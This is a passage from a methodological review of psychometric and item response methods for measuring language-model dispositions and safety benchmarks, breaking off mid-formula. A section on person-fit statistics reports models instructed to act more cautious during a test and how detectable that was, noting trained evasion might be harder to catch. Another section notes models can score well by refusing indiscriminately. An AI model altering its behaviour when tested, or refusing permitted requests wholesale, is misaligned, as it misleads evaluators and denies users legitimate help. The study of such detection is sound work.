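Bias accounts for 81 to 90% of the variation in the models' raw answers, but a much smaller share of the variation in their personality scores, because scoring a nearly balanced inventory removes most of the bias. The neuroticism scale has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, so 1 − 2p is 0.1 and the bias contributes only a hundredth of its variance to the score. If bias made up 84% of the raw variance, it would make up about 5% of the variance in neuroticism scores, compared with 84% on an all-forward scale. For the IPIP-NEO, the main finding is therefore that little variation is left once scoring has removed most of the bias, rather than that bias has corrupted the scores. Most models have similar scores, near the middle of the scale.

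The equation also assumes that the bias adds the same amount to every answer, which cannot hold near the ends of a scale. A model with a trait of 4.5 and a bias of 1 should have a forward mean of 5.5, but the scale stops at 5. A forward mean of 5 and a reverse mean of 2.5 give a trait estimate of 4.25 and a bias estimate of 0.75, both too small. A model that always answers 5 has a trait estimate of exactly 3, which looks like average neuroticism even though its answers contain no information about neuroticism.

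Other assumptions matter less. If trait and bias are correlated, the formula for the share no longer holds exactly, but the covariance of F and R is still Var(b) − Var(θ), so its sign still shows which varies more. If all respondents find the reverse-keyed statements easier to endorse, everyone's bias estimate rises by the same amount and the correlation does not change. Because of this shift, the bias estimate for any one model deserves less confidence than the comparison between models and people.

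Each model counts as one respondent in its default state. The open models ran at a temperature of zero, so they always gave their most probable answer. This can make a slight preference look absolute. For example, a model that gives the rating 4 a probability of 0.34 and the rating 3 a probability of 0.33 will answer 4 every time. Meyer and colleagues think it implausible that random sampling would change much, given the size of the effects. That seems right for the difference between models and people, but less certain for the bias of a particular model.

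They also conclude that even the most capable models remain outside the human range, but the evidence is mixed. The proprietary models' bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. It was consistently larger than the human figure only when they compared models with the average of all human answers. They prefer this comparison because averaging removes noise, but it also cancels out real biases in opposite directions, which makes people look less biased than they are. With only ten proprietary models, it is hard to say more than that their bias is smaller and has not disappeared.

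### What the bias is, and what it is not

In people, the best-known response bias is *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Some of the 56 models lean towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so a general tendency to agree cannot explain their bias. Meyer and colleagues do not propose a cause.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also looked for acquiescence and did not find it. He gave five models legal texts and asked the same question in several ways. In the neutral version, a model had to call a contract clause "valid" or "void". The other versions asked for a yes or no answer to whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed. In English, answers equivalent to "void" rose by 31% to 203% when the question changed from neutral to yes-or-no.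 Braun concludes that the models tend to answer "no" regardless of what it means in context.

Braun's counts for the "disagree" version do not support this well. GPT-4o chose the first answer, the equivalent of "valid", 2,129 times in the neutral version. A consistent model would then say "no" 2,129 times when asked whether it disagreed with that answer, but GPT-4o said "no" only 1,476 times. The other four models also said "no" less often than consistency required. Braun reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing the 1,476 with the 1,265 times that GPT-4o chose the second answer. Two other readings fit the figures better. The models may have rejected the suggested answer more often under every yes-or-no wording, or the neutral version may have favoured whichever answer came first. On any of these readings, a researcher who corrects only for yea-saying will miss the bias.

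*Social desirability* is the tendency to give answers that make one look good, and psychologists have studied it since the 1950s. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes an item from one of the classic scales for detecting it: "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Hardly anyone can truthfully agree, so a respondent who agrees with many such statements is probably trying to look good.

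A respondent who wants to look calm disagrees with "I worry about things" and agrees with "I keep my cool". The forward mean falls and the reverse mean rises, as they would for someone who really is calm, so in the equation social desirability is part of θ and not of b. A model with a forward mean of 1.4 and a reverse mean of 4.6 has a trait estimate of 1.4 and a bias of zero, and balanced keying cannot show whether that estimate reflects calmness or social desirability. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) fits this account. Big Five scores leaned towards the desirable ends in every model tested, and reverse-coding the items reduced the effect without removing it. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could also identify a personality test from as few as five questions, with over 90% accuracy.

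Models can also usually tell what a questionnaire item measures. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked models to match items to traits and values. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the models averaged between 0.69 and 0.83 for four standard questionnaires, but 0.09 for realistic user queries paired with possible replies. The researchers then rewrote the questionnaire items to be less obvious. "Is talkative", for example, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going when others have run out of things to say. The trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers across a 44-item personality questionnaire before the rewriting, and 24% afterwards. The drop was smaller and less certain for a questionnaire on values. These results suggest that models answer consistently partly because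 they recognise the trait, though some of the drop may have occurred because the rewritten items measure the trait less well.

This can be partly reconciled with the near-zero consistency on balanced instruments, because the two findings concern different comparisons. Song and colleagues looked at variation between items within one model, and Meyer and colleagues at variation between models. If every model describes itself as agreeable and unneurotic to about the same degree, the trait an item belongs to will explain a lot of the variation within each model and very little of the variation between models. Some tension remains, because this shared tendency should push the trait estimates towards the desirable ends, but the estimates for the 56 models lie mostly near the midpoint.

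A researcher can reduce social desirability bias by making respondents choose between statements that sound equally good. Okada and colleagues put 60 statements into 30 pairs, each pairing two different traits with closely matched desirability. Nine models played 50 invented characters, once with instructions to answer honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. When the models rated statements one at a time, the second instruction shifted scores in the desirable direction in all 45 combinations of model and trait. When they chose within pairs, the shift was statistically significant in only four. Scores from the paired version usually matched the characters' intended personalities less closely, though that version also collected half as many answers. The experiment measures how far a model can distort its answers on request, which may differ from how far it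 does so by default.

### A stable bias and a stable difference

Meyer and colleagues found biases that were stable in direction and size, especially within one inventory. The repeatable profiles that Shao and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to a fixed preference for one end of the scale.

Models do seem to differ in stable ways that go beyond such a preference. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate over 100,000 words for qualities such as pleasantness, concreteness and association with men or women. Every model rated every word on a given quality five times, so the researchers could split each rating y of word i by model j on repetition k:

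yᵢⱼₖ = μ + τᵢ + βⱼ + ιᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

μ is the overall average, and τ is what the models agree on about a word. β is a model's general lean towards high or low ratings, and ι is how far it departs from the other models on a particular word after allowing for that lean. The remaining variation is noise. The ι term accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34% for gender association. A model's departures on one quality were easier to predict from its own departures on the other qualities than from other models' departures.

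This is better evidence of individuality than a recurring questionnaire profile, but β only captures a bias that adds the same amount to every rating. A model that uses the ends of the scale more than the others do will rate high words too high and low words too low, and this habit appears as individuality in the equation. A distinctive pattern of word ratings is also very different from a disposition such as caution, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether it predicts any behaviour.

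### Balancing keying and option order

A researcher who wants to measure caution in medical advice could write "I mention side effects even when users have not asked about them" and, as its reverse, "I keep answers about medicines short and free of warnings". Half the items for each trait should be reverse-keyed, and each reversed item should state the opposite behaviour directly instead of adding "not". But even people's answers appear somewhat less consistent as the share of reverse-keyed items rises, and psychologists suspect that reversed statements often measure the trait a little less well.

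Meyer and colleagues suggest an alternative that takes less work, though nobody has yet tested it. The researcher would leave the statements unchanged and reverse the response scale for half of them, so that 1 means strong agreement on some items and 5 does on others. Reversing the scale for every item does not help, because the bias still affects all the items in the same direction. Reversing half would expose a preference for high numbers, but not a preference for agreeing.

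Combining reverse-keyed items with a reversed scale separates a lean towards agreement from a lean towards high numbers. If the model with a forward mean of 4.2 and a reverse mean of 3.4 answers the same items with the scale reversed, its means might be 3.6 and 2.8 after the answers are converted so that 5 again means strong agreement. The trait estimate is still 3.4, but the bias estimate drops from 0.8 to 0.2. Reversing the scale doesn't affect the lean towards agreement but changes the sign of the lean towards high numbers. The lean towards agreement is therefore (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5, and the lean towards high numbers is (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.3. Song and colleagues presented their scales in both directions and averaged the results, which cancels the lean towards high numbers but leaves the lean towards agreement.

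For choices, the gamble should be option A in half the problems and option B in the other half, and this order should not vary with anything else that matters. In one of Meyer and colleagues' risk tasks, the position of the risky option varied with whether the problem involved gains or losses. A model that gambles to avoid losses but not to make gains could therefore appear to favour a label. In half of the scenarios, the user should mention the bold course first. Paired statements should also swap sides, since a model may tend to pick the left one.

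Researchers should also report the forward and reverse means separately, because the combined score hides the difference between them. They should not assign a trait score to a model that gives the same answer to every item, even though the scoring formula will produce an ordinary-looking 3.

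## Fitting an item response model

Averaging the answers wastes information even on a balanced test, because an average counts every item equally. Suppose nearly every model refuses to write a phishing email, but only about half refuse when the user describes it as training material for staff. Refusing the training version reveals more about how strict a model is than refusing the plain request, which reveals very little. IRT uses the table of responses to estimate how much each item reveals, and about which models.

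### The two-parameter logistic

Let θ be a model's refusal strictness, and let the item be the request for a training email. In the two-parameter logistic (2PL), the probability that the model refuses is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The *difficulty* b is the level of strictness at which a model is equally likely to refuse or comply. The term comes from school tests and is awkward here, since a high b only means that a model has to be very strict before it is likely to refuse. The *discrimination* a is how sharply the probability of refusal changes around that point. To fix the scale, programs commonly assume that θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among the models.

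If a = 2 and b = 0.5, a model with θ = 0.5 refuses with probability 0.50, because the exponent is zero. A model with θ = 1.5 refuses with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88, and a model with θ = −0.5 refuses with probability 0.12. If the discrimination a were only 0.5, the three probabilities would be 0.50, 0.62 and 0.38, and one response would barely help to tell the models apart.

To estimate a model's θ, a program looks at its whole row of responses. If the responses are independent once θ is fixed, the probability of the row is the product of P for every refusal and 1 − P for every compliance. The program picks the θ that makes this product largest, which is the θ that satisfies

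Σ aⱼxⱼ = Σ aⱼPⱼ(θ)

where xⱼ is 1 if the model refused item j and 0 if it complied. The left side is the number of refusals, weighted by discrimination. The right side is the weighted number one would expect from a model with trait θ. So the 2PL amounts to a weighted total converted to a new scale, and the weights often matter less than one might hope. *The “New Psychometrics”*, a textbook chapter on IRT, cites correlations above 0.97 between plain totals and IRT scores in ordinary human samples. IRT is more useful when respondents have answered different items, or when the researcher needs to know how precise each score is.

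### How precise a score is

An item's *information* is how much a single response to it narrows down θ. For the 2PL it is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

P(1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5, so an item gives the most information about models whose θ is near its difficulty. For the example item, the information is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 at θ = 0.5 and 4 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.42 at θ = 1.5. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the trait estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. Twenty-five such items give a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.20 for a model at θ = 0.5 and 1/√10.5 = 0.31 for a model at θ = 1.5.

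For a model at θ = 3, which refuses 99% of these requests, the total information is only 0.67 and the standard error is 1.2. This error is larger than the assumed standard deviation of the models, so the test is nearly useless for a model that strict. Classical test theory would not show this loss of precision because it gives a single reliability for the whole test.

The information formula squares discrimination, so four items with a = 1 are needed to match one item with a = 2 at its best point. Highly discriminating items are therefore very attractive to anyone who wants a short test. But squaring also magnifies errors in a, and the formula treats a and b as exactly known even though the researcher has estimated them from the same table.

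### How many parameters an item needs

The Rasch model, also called the one-parameter logistic, gives every item the same discrimination. If we add an item with a = 0.5 and b = 0 to the example, a language model at θ = 0 refuses the training email with probability 0.27 and the new item with probability 0.50. At θ = 1.5, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.68. The curves cross at about θ = 0.67, so which request is more likely to be refused depends on the language model's θ. In the Rasch model the curves never cross, and every row with the same number of refusals gets the same trait estimate. Some psychometricians defend the Rasch model on principle and consider this shared estimate a strength, while critics think it wastes information.

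The three-parameter logistic adds a floor c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

In multiple-choice tests, the lower limit c allows for lucky guesses. In a refusal test, it could allow for errors by the judge, the program that labels each response as a refusal or not. If the judge labels 20% of compliant answers as refusals, a model that never refuses will seem to refuse 20% of the time. A four-parameter version also sets an upper limit below 1 on the probability of a refusal label.

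Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, compared all four versions in what they believe is the largest psychometric analysis of safety benchmarks so far. They put the 5,255 items of eight benchmarks to 192 models, collecting one response per item at temperature zero, and dropped the items on which every model scored the same, which left 5,067. (One of the senior authors is Voudouris, whose criticism of data-driven IRT applies to much of this work, since the difficulties again come only from the responses.)

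The estimated discriminations varied by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark, and a statistical test rejected equal discriminations on all eight. The 2PL had a better AIC, which weighs fit against the number of parameters, than the Rasch model on every benchmark. The Rasch model had a better BIC, which penalizes parameters more heavily, on seven. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute the BIC result to the size of the penalty when the 2PL adds 200 to 1,300 discriminations per benchmark and there are only about 170 models. That is correct, but 170 models are also too few to determine so many discriminations very well.

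Adding a floor improved AIC only on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, perhaps because the judge was lenient. Adding a ceiling never helped. On several benchmarks the four-parameter model fitted worse than the three-parameter model. Since the four-parameter model includes the three-parameter model as a special case, the program must have failed to find the best fit on those benchmarks.

### Binary answers or probabilities

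A model that gives "refuse" a probability of 0.52 and a model that gives it 0.98 both score 1 if the program records only the likelier option. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, keep the difference by letting the response be a fraction. Their method, fractional-response IRT, assumes that a reported probability and a binary answer have the same expected value, μ, given by the 2PL. With η = a(θ − b), each combination of model and item contributes

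W log(1 + exp(η)) − Yη

to a total that the program minimises. W is the number of responses and Y is their sum, so Y could be 1 from a single refusal, 0.52 from a reported probability, or 7 from ten sampled replies. The slope of this expression with respect to η is Wμ − Y. It averages zero whenever the responses match the curve on average, and this holds for fractions as well as for zeros and ones. (Their version multiplies a by 1.702, a traditional constant that makes the logistic curve resemble the normal one. The example item would then have a discrimination of 1.18 instead of 2, so discriminations from different papers are not always comparable.)

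A probability is usually a less noisy measurement than a binary response, just as knowing a coin's bias tells you more than seeing one toss. In simulations, adding models with probability responses improved the item estimates more efficiently than adding models with binary ones. Adding binary responses to a sample that already had precise probabilities could increase the error, because the method weights every response equally.

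The assumption of equal expected values is a strong one, because the probability of the next word under one prompt may differ from the chance that a model reaches the same answer after pages of reasoning. Takayama and Shimizu combined probability data from one public leaderboard with binary data from another on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and found systematic shifts in trait estimates between the two evaluation procedures. Probabilities are also not available for many commercial models. A refusal in free text has no single word whose probability could be used, so a researcher would probably have to sample several replies and enter the number of refusals.

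### Missing answers

Refusing is the scored response on a refusal benchmark, but on most other tests of disposition it produces a missing value that the analyst has to interpret.

A model might decline to comment on 80 of 100 political statements, take the liberal side on 15 and take the conservative side on 5. It is 75% liberal if the refusals are left out, but a centrist with a slight liberal lean if they count as neutral. Leaving out missing answers is harmless if, among models with the same trait level, declining is unrelated to what the model would have answered. IRT can then place models that answered different statements on one scale, because it takes each statement's location into account. But a model trained to avoid controversy probably declines the statements on which its answers would have been most revealing.

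*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) measures how models decline to answer as well as what they answer. Its 105-item ideology test lets models decline items, and its analysis has two stages. First, a 2PL estimates how strongly each model tends to avoid items and how strongly each item tends to be avoided. Then a partial-credit model, which extends the Rasch model to ordered categories, estimates ideological leaning from the answers that models did give. The imaginary model above would get a high avoidance score and a liberal ideology score, the second based on only 20 answers.

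To mark out the scale, Wachter and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.2 and ChatGPT 3.5 to represent liberal and conservative positions. Models without this training often avoided the items, and the researchers conclude that earlier claims of partisan bias in such models are doubtful. The two stages help prevent avoiding an item from being counted as an opinion, but they can't recover opinions that a model did not express, so the estimated leaning describes only the statements it responded to.

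The trained models that define the scale also come from only two families, so they amount to few independent respondents. Querying them more often would reduce noise but, as Takayama and Shimizu point out, would not add respondents. The extra queries would therefore provide little information about how sharply an item distinguishes between models in other families.

### Few models and many items

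A human test might have fifty items and several thousand respondents. OR-Bench-Hard, one of the eight safety benchmarks, has 1,318 items, so fitting the 2PL means estimating two parameters per item, or 2,636 in total, from fewer than 200 rows of data.

With so few rows, some items will separate the models perfectly by chance. Suppose six models have trait levels of −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the upper three refuse an item while the lower three comply. With b = 0, the probability of this result is 0.38 if a = 2, 0.74 if a = 4, and 0.99 if a = 10. A steeper curve always fits such an item better, so the estimate of a has no upper limit. Similarly, the estimate of b can drift towards minus infinity for an item that nearly every model refuses.

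These errors matter most when a researcher picks the best items for a short test, because some of the items with the highest estimated discrimination are there by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect by splitting the models into two random halves and fitting the 2PL to each. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked how much of it remained in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, only 28% remained, so an item with an estimate of 10 in the first half would typically have an estimate of about 3 in the second. On HarmBench, 38% remained.

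A *prior* reduces the problem. It is a distribution, chosen before fitting, that expresses which parameter values are plausible. The program then searches for values that fit the responses without being too implausible. One common choice for a is a log-normal distribution centred on 1, which puts 95% of discriminations between about 0.14 and 7. With this prior, a handful of models that happen to line up perfectly can no longer push the estimate to 50, though a large number of them could still raise it. With a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal one on the item intercept (−ab, the log-odds of refusal at θ = 0), the retained discrimination rose to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

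Some of this improvement is automatic. A prior that forced every discrimination to equal 1 would give 100% retention without measuring anything about the items. This concern is smaller here because the priors left most of the estimates almost unchanged, and tests built from the resulting parameters worked on models outside the calibration sample. Still, splitting the models into random halves probably gives better results than a new developer's models would. Alibaba's Qwen models make up 36 of the 192, so most of them have closely related models in both halves. Splitting by developer would be a stricter check.

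### Eight benchmarks and three factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark, which gave every model eight trait estimates. They then looked for a smaller number of factors behind the correlations among these estimates, using the 134 models with a valid score on every item. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They chose three, but consider it firmly established only that there are at least two.

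| Benchmark | What it tests | How responses are scored | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
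| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Similarity measure | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Searching for fixed phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm in health requests | Searching for fixed phrases | Contextual harm |

The evidence for refusal strictness is the strongest. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and both correlate at around −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for not refusing. A model can therefore do well on the harm benchmarks by refusing indiscriminately. Averaging all three scores obscures this because gains on the harm benchmarks partly cancel losses on OR-Bench-Hard. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging all eight benchmarks raised the rank correlation between a random 25-item test and the full score from 0.65 to 0.82.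 No method of choosing better items improved it by as much. However, the reversed average measures how strictly a model refuses, which does not necessarily indicate how safe it is.

The names of the other two factors are harder to accept. Half of "truthfulness" is a benchmark about refusing harmful requests, and half of "contextual harm" is AdvBench, which consists of direct harmful requests. The factors may instead reflect how the benchmarks were scored. In the table, all four benchmarks scored by language models fall under one factor, and the only two scored by searching for fixed phrases fall under another. If a model often opens its refusals with an unusual phrase, a phrase search will miss them on both of those benchmarks, and the two scores will correlate whatever the requests were about. The choice of judge doesn't explain the reversed sign of OR-Bench-Hard, however. Scoring all the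 responses with one judge would show how much of the three-factor structure remains. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that the factor names summarise correlations and are not validated constructs.

### One safety trait per benchmark

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, also fitted a 2PL to each of six safety benchmarks, but they call the trait "latent safety ability" each time and do not analyse how the six are related. The term means very different things on different benchmarks. WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons and treats wrong answers as safe, so a model is rated safer if it knows less biology or hides what it knows. On HarmBench, safety ability means refusing requests. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait, since a model could resist direct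 harmful requests and still be vulnerable to instructions hidden in a document. The three-factor result makes this look like a central problem, at least for anyone who wants to add the benchmark scores together.

They also report that IRT can distinguish between models that ordinary scores cannot tell apart. On a benchmark of 1,000 adversarial dialogues, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, but their trait estimates ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The trait estimates of two models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 differed by nearly five units.

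Much of that spread comes from the logistic scale. The two models had about 43 failures and 1 failure. If all items were alike with a discrimination of 1, and the program used no prior, one more failure would lower the estimate by 0.7 units for the model with 1 failure and by 0.02 for the model with 43. The scale stretches the differences that depend on the fewest responses, and the standard error grows with them, as it did for the model at θ = 3 above. Using trait estimates instead of plain scores hardly changes the ranking, since the two had rank correlations of at least 0.97 on all six benchmarks.

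The unit is also not a standard deviation of these 77 models. If it were, and the traits were normally distributed, about 12% of the models would lie above 1.19, but at least 87% do. The default prior on difficulty, which is centred on zero, may be responsible. If it pulls the difficulties of very easy items towards zero, the program has to place the models far above zero.

### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test chooses each item based on the answers so far. The program starts with a trait estimate of 0 and gives the item that is most informative at that value. Suppose that item has a = 2 and b = 0, and the model refuses. With a standard normal prior on θ, the estimate rises to about 0.5. The training email, which has a difficulty of 0.5, is now a better choice than an item with a difficulty of 0. The program stops after a fixed number of items or when the standard error is small enough.

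*The "New Psychometrics"* compares adaptive testing to high jumping, where nobody asks an Olympic athlete to start at half a metre. The method has a drawback for people, because everyone fails about half the items on a good adaptive test, and anxious people tend to try less hard after failing. Language models avoid this problem if each item is given in a fresh conversation, because earlier failures then can't affect later answers.

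Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the item parameters on 75% of the models and tested the other 25%, repeating this for 20 random splits. Ten adaptively chosen items estimated full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18 to 34% less error than ten random items. The resulting model rankings correlated with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94, at 1 to 3% of the cost of a full evaluation.

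The advantage of adaptive testing over random subsets shrinks quickly as tests get longer. It was 4 to 21% at 25 items, and at 50 items random subsets matched or beat the adaptive test on five of the eight benchmarks. The advantage lasted longer on the average of all eight, with one benchmark reversed. On that average, the adaptive test had 22% less error at 25 items, random subsets needed about 55 items to match its 25-item error, and the two converged beyond 100 items.

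They also built fixed 25-item tests for each of the three factors. These tests had clearly lower errors than random sets of the same size for refusal strictness (0.047 against 0.062) and truthfulness (0.041 against 0.048). For contextual harm, the difference was negligible (0.065 against 0.067).

Spagliardi and colleagues found savings that varied even more. They counted how many adaptively chosen items it took for the ranking of ten held-out models to correlate at 0.90 with the full ranking. AIR-Bench 2024 took only 6 of its 5,694 items, and WMDP took 78 of 1,273. HarmBench took 17 of 400, but randomly chosen items did equally well. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test with 11,435 items, the correlation was only 0.82 after 3,000 adaptively chosen items, while about 556 random ones were enough to reach 0.90.

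They say random subsets catch up on AIR-Bench because it has few highly discriminating items. An adaptive test uses these up early, and a larger random subset will include many of them anyway. SafetyBench seems to need a further explanation. With ten models held out, only 19 remained to estimate over 22,000 item parameters, so many of the items that looked most informative probably did so by chance. WMDP had the same 19 models and no such failure, but it has far fewer items that could look informative by chance. Random subsets are also less vulnerable to a bad fit than adaptive ones, because their average score estimates the benchmark score whether or not the 2PL is right.

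A short test can at best reproduce the full test's scores, so if HarmBench does not predict how a model behaves in use, ten well-chosen HarmBench items will not either.

### Responses that do not fit

Suppose three requests each have a discrimination of 2, and their difficulties are −1, 0 and 1, where a higher difficulty means that fewer models refuse. One model refuses the requests at −1 and 0 and complies with the one at 1. Another refuses the requests at 0 and 1 and complies with the one at −1. The two models get the same trait estimate, but the first pattern is e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as the second at any given trait level.

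*Person-fit* statistics measure how improbable a row of responses is. The one that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use, called l_z, starts from the logarithm of the row's probability at the estimated trait level:

l = Σ [xⱼ ln Pⱼ + (1 − xⱼ) ln(1 − Pⱼ)]

The person-fit statistic l_z starts with l, the log-likelihood of a model's responses at its estimated trait level, then subtracts the value of l expected at that level and divides by the standard deviation of l. A strongly negative l_z means the model's responses are odd for a model with its overall score. Psychologists use such statistics to find cheating and careless answering.

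To see whether l_z could detect a model that alters its behaviour for a test, the researchers instructed some models to be more cautious than usual, either on all 196 HarmBench items or on only some of them. With a threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, l_z flagged 57 of 61 runs with selective caution, but only 11 of 31 runs with caution throughout. A model that becomes stricter on every item responds like a model that is ordinarily strict, so its responses fit the 2PL well.

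Detecting that change requires an earlier score for comparison. Caution throughout the test raised the trait estimate by a median of 1.69 units, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for selective caution. Comparing the estimate from a 40-item test with the model's earlier estimate caught 84% of the runs with caution throughout. Using both methods together caught 94 to 97% of all runs, but it also gives an honest model two chances to set off a false alarm.

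If 50 of 1,000 runs involved selective caution, the threshold would flag about 47 of them along with 95 honest runs, so about two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms. The altered behaviour came from simple instructions, and a model trained to avoid detection might be much harder to catch.

A third method compares individual responses with stored ones from the same model to check whether a company still serves the model it claims to. One service's answers to 33.6% of TruthfulQA items differed from those it had given under the same name two months earlier. The researchers expected about 2% to differ through ordinary variation, so the service's behaviour had evidently changed.

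An odd row can also have a benign cause. A developer may have trained a model heavily on medical safety and lightly on fraud, so that it refuses some requests that most models accept and accepts some that most refuse. The 2PL can represent this only as misfit.

### Items that favour particular models

Since a is positive, a model with a higher θ has a higher probability of success on every item in the 2PL, though discrimination changes the size of the gap. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* gives a counterexample from a reasoning benchmark of 5,761 items. Two models based on Llama 3, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differ by only seven correct answers, but OpenBuddy does better on the order of adjectives and Smaug does better on logical deduction. Their θs would be nearly identical, so the 2PL would predict nearly identical results for both models on each task.

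The latent-space item response model allows for such differences by placing models and items on a map:

log(P / (1 − P)) = θₘ + βᵢ − ‖zₘ − wᵢ‖

Here θₘ is the model's overall level and βᵢ is the item's easiness. The last term is the distance between the model's position z and the item's position w, so each model does relatively well on the items close to it. If θ + β = 1, a model succeeds with probability 0.62 on an item at a distance of 0.5 and with probability 0.27 on an item at a distance of 2. The program estimates the positions from the responses alone, so the researcher has to work out afterwards what nearby items have in common.

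Questions often clustered on the map by their correct answer. A set of 250 navigation questions split into two clusters, one containing the 145 questions whose answer was "No" and the other the 105 whose answer was "Yes". Some of what looks like a difference in skill may therefore be the response bias that reverse-keyed items are meant to expose, although questions with different answers could also differ in content. The researchers estimated how much such answer categories contributed to the score of each of 1,348 models. Two models differed by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761, but removing this contribution moved them hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking.

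Nobody seems to have drawn such a map for refusals, and there would be fewer models to draw it from. A two-dimensional map adds two coordinates for every model and every item. For the eight safety benchmarks, that would mean over 10,000 extra numbers to estimate from 192 models. A researcher who suspects that the topic of a request matters, such as medicine or fraud, could instead estimate a separate trait for each topic, which would add far fewer numbers.

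## Traits that can be too weak or too strong

A model that refuses every request gets the highest possible estimate of refusal strictness, though it is not useful. The 2PL can describe this behaviour if the scored response is refusal, because stricter models refuse more often. But the 2PL's curve only rises as the trait increases, so it cannot represent how well a model chooses when too much of the trait is as harmful as too little.

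A model can choose badly because it has too little or too much risk aversion, whereas greater ability, in arithmetic for example, rarely makes performance worse. Suppose a model has to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the 50% chance of $30 is the best option. A reckless model takes the 1% gamble and an overcautious one takes the $10, so the probability of choosing the best option rises with risk aversion and then falls.

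Researchers can sometimes avoid the difficulty by splitting the test. Scores rise with strictness on HarmBench and fall with it on OR-Bench-Hard, so neither benchmark needs a curve that changes direction. An item that both strict and lax models get wrong needs a curve with a peak.

### Ideal points in attitude research

An abolitionist would disagree with the statement "The death penalty is right for a few crimes, but courts impose it too often," and so would someone who wants to execute every murderer. In an *ideal-point* model, also called an unfolding model, the probability of agreement is highest where the respondent's position matches the statement's and falls with distance in either direction. In *The application of an unfolding model of the PIRT type*, Andrich (1988) made this probability depend on the squared distance between person and statement. The model fitted responses to a set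 of statements about capital punishment.

Andrich also showed that an item's information has two peaks. The response curve is flat at the top, so a small change in a person's position there hardly affects their chance of agreeing. A statement is therefore most informative about people some distance to either side of it, while a 2PL item is most informative about respondents at its difficulty.

Roberts, Donoghue and Laughlin (2000), in *A General Item Response Theory Model for Unfolding Unidimensional Polytomous Responses*, extended the approach to rating scales by distinguishing people who disagree "from below" from people who disagree "from above". A yes-or-no statement then has four underlying answers, two of which count as agreement. If d is the respondent's trait minus the statement's location, a is the discrimination and τ sets the width of the peak, then

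P(agree) = (exp(a(d − τ)) + exp(a(2d − τ))) / (1 + exp(a(d − τ)) + exp(a(2d − τ)) + exp(3ad))

In the denominator, the 1 represents disagreement from below and exp(3ad) represents disagreement from above. With a = 1 and τ = −2, the probability of agreement is 0.88 at the statement's location and 0.28 three units away on either side.

Lei and Rodriguez (2026) object in *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* that the curve is always symmetric and always falls at both ends. People at both political extremes might reject the statement that there are more important issues than undocumented immigration. They should then agree that undocumented immigration is an important issue, but the curve cannot represent a statement that both extremes endorse.

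Psychologists disagree about how often personality tests need such curves. In *Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs*, Tay and Ng (2018) compare ability items to hurdles, but say people respond to a self-description by judging how closely it matches them. Standard inventories hide this difference because their designers leave out mid-scale statements and reverse the scoring of low-end statements. In some studies Tay and Ng describe, ideal-point scores revealed an inverted-U relationship between conscientiousness and job performance more often than ordinary scores did, but other studies found no practical difference. *Multidimensional Generalized Partial Preference Model for Forced-Choice Items* argues instead that rising curves are simpler and generally work well for personality. That seems reasonable for inventories without mid-scale statements, but it does not help with the three-way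 gamble.

### Multiplying two logistic curves

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, apply the idea to choices by language models. Each item has an interval from L to U, the range of trait levels at which a model is likely to choose well. One logistic curve rises around L, where a model stops having too little of the trait. Another falls around U, where it starts to have too much. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), their product is

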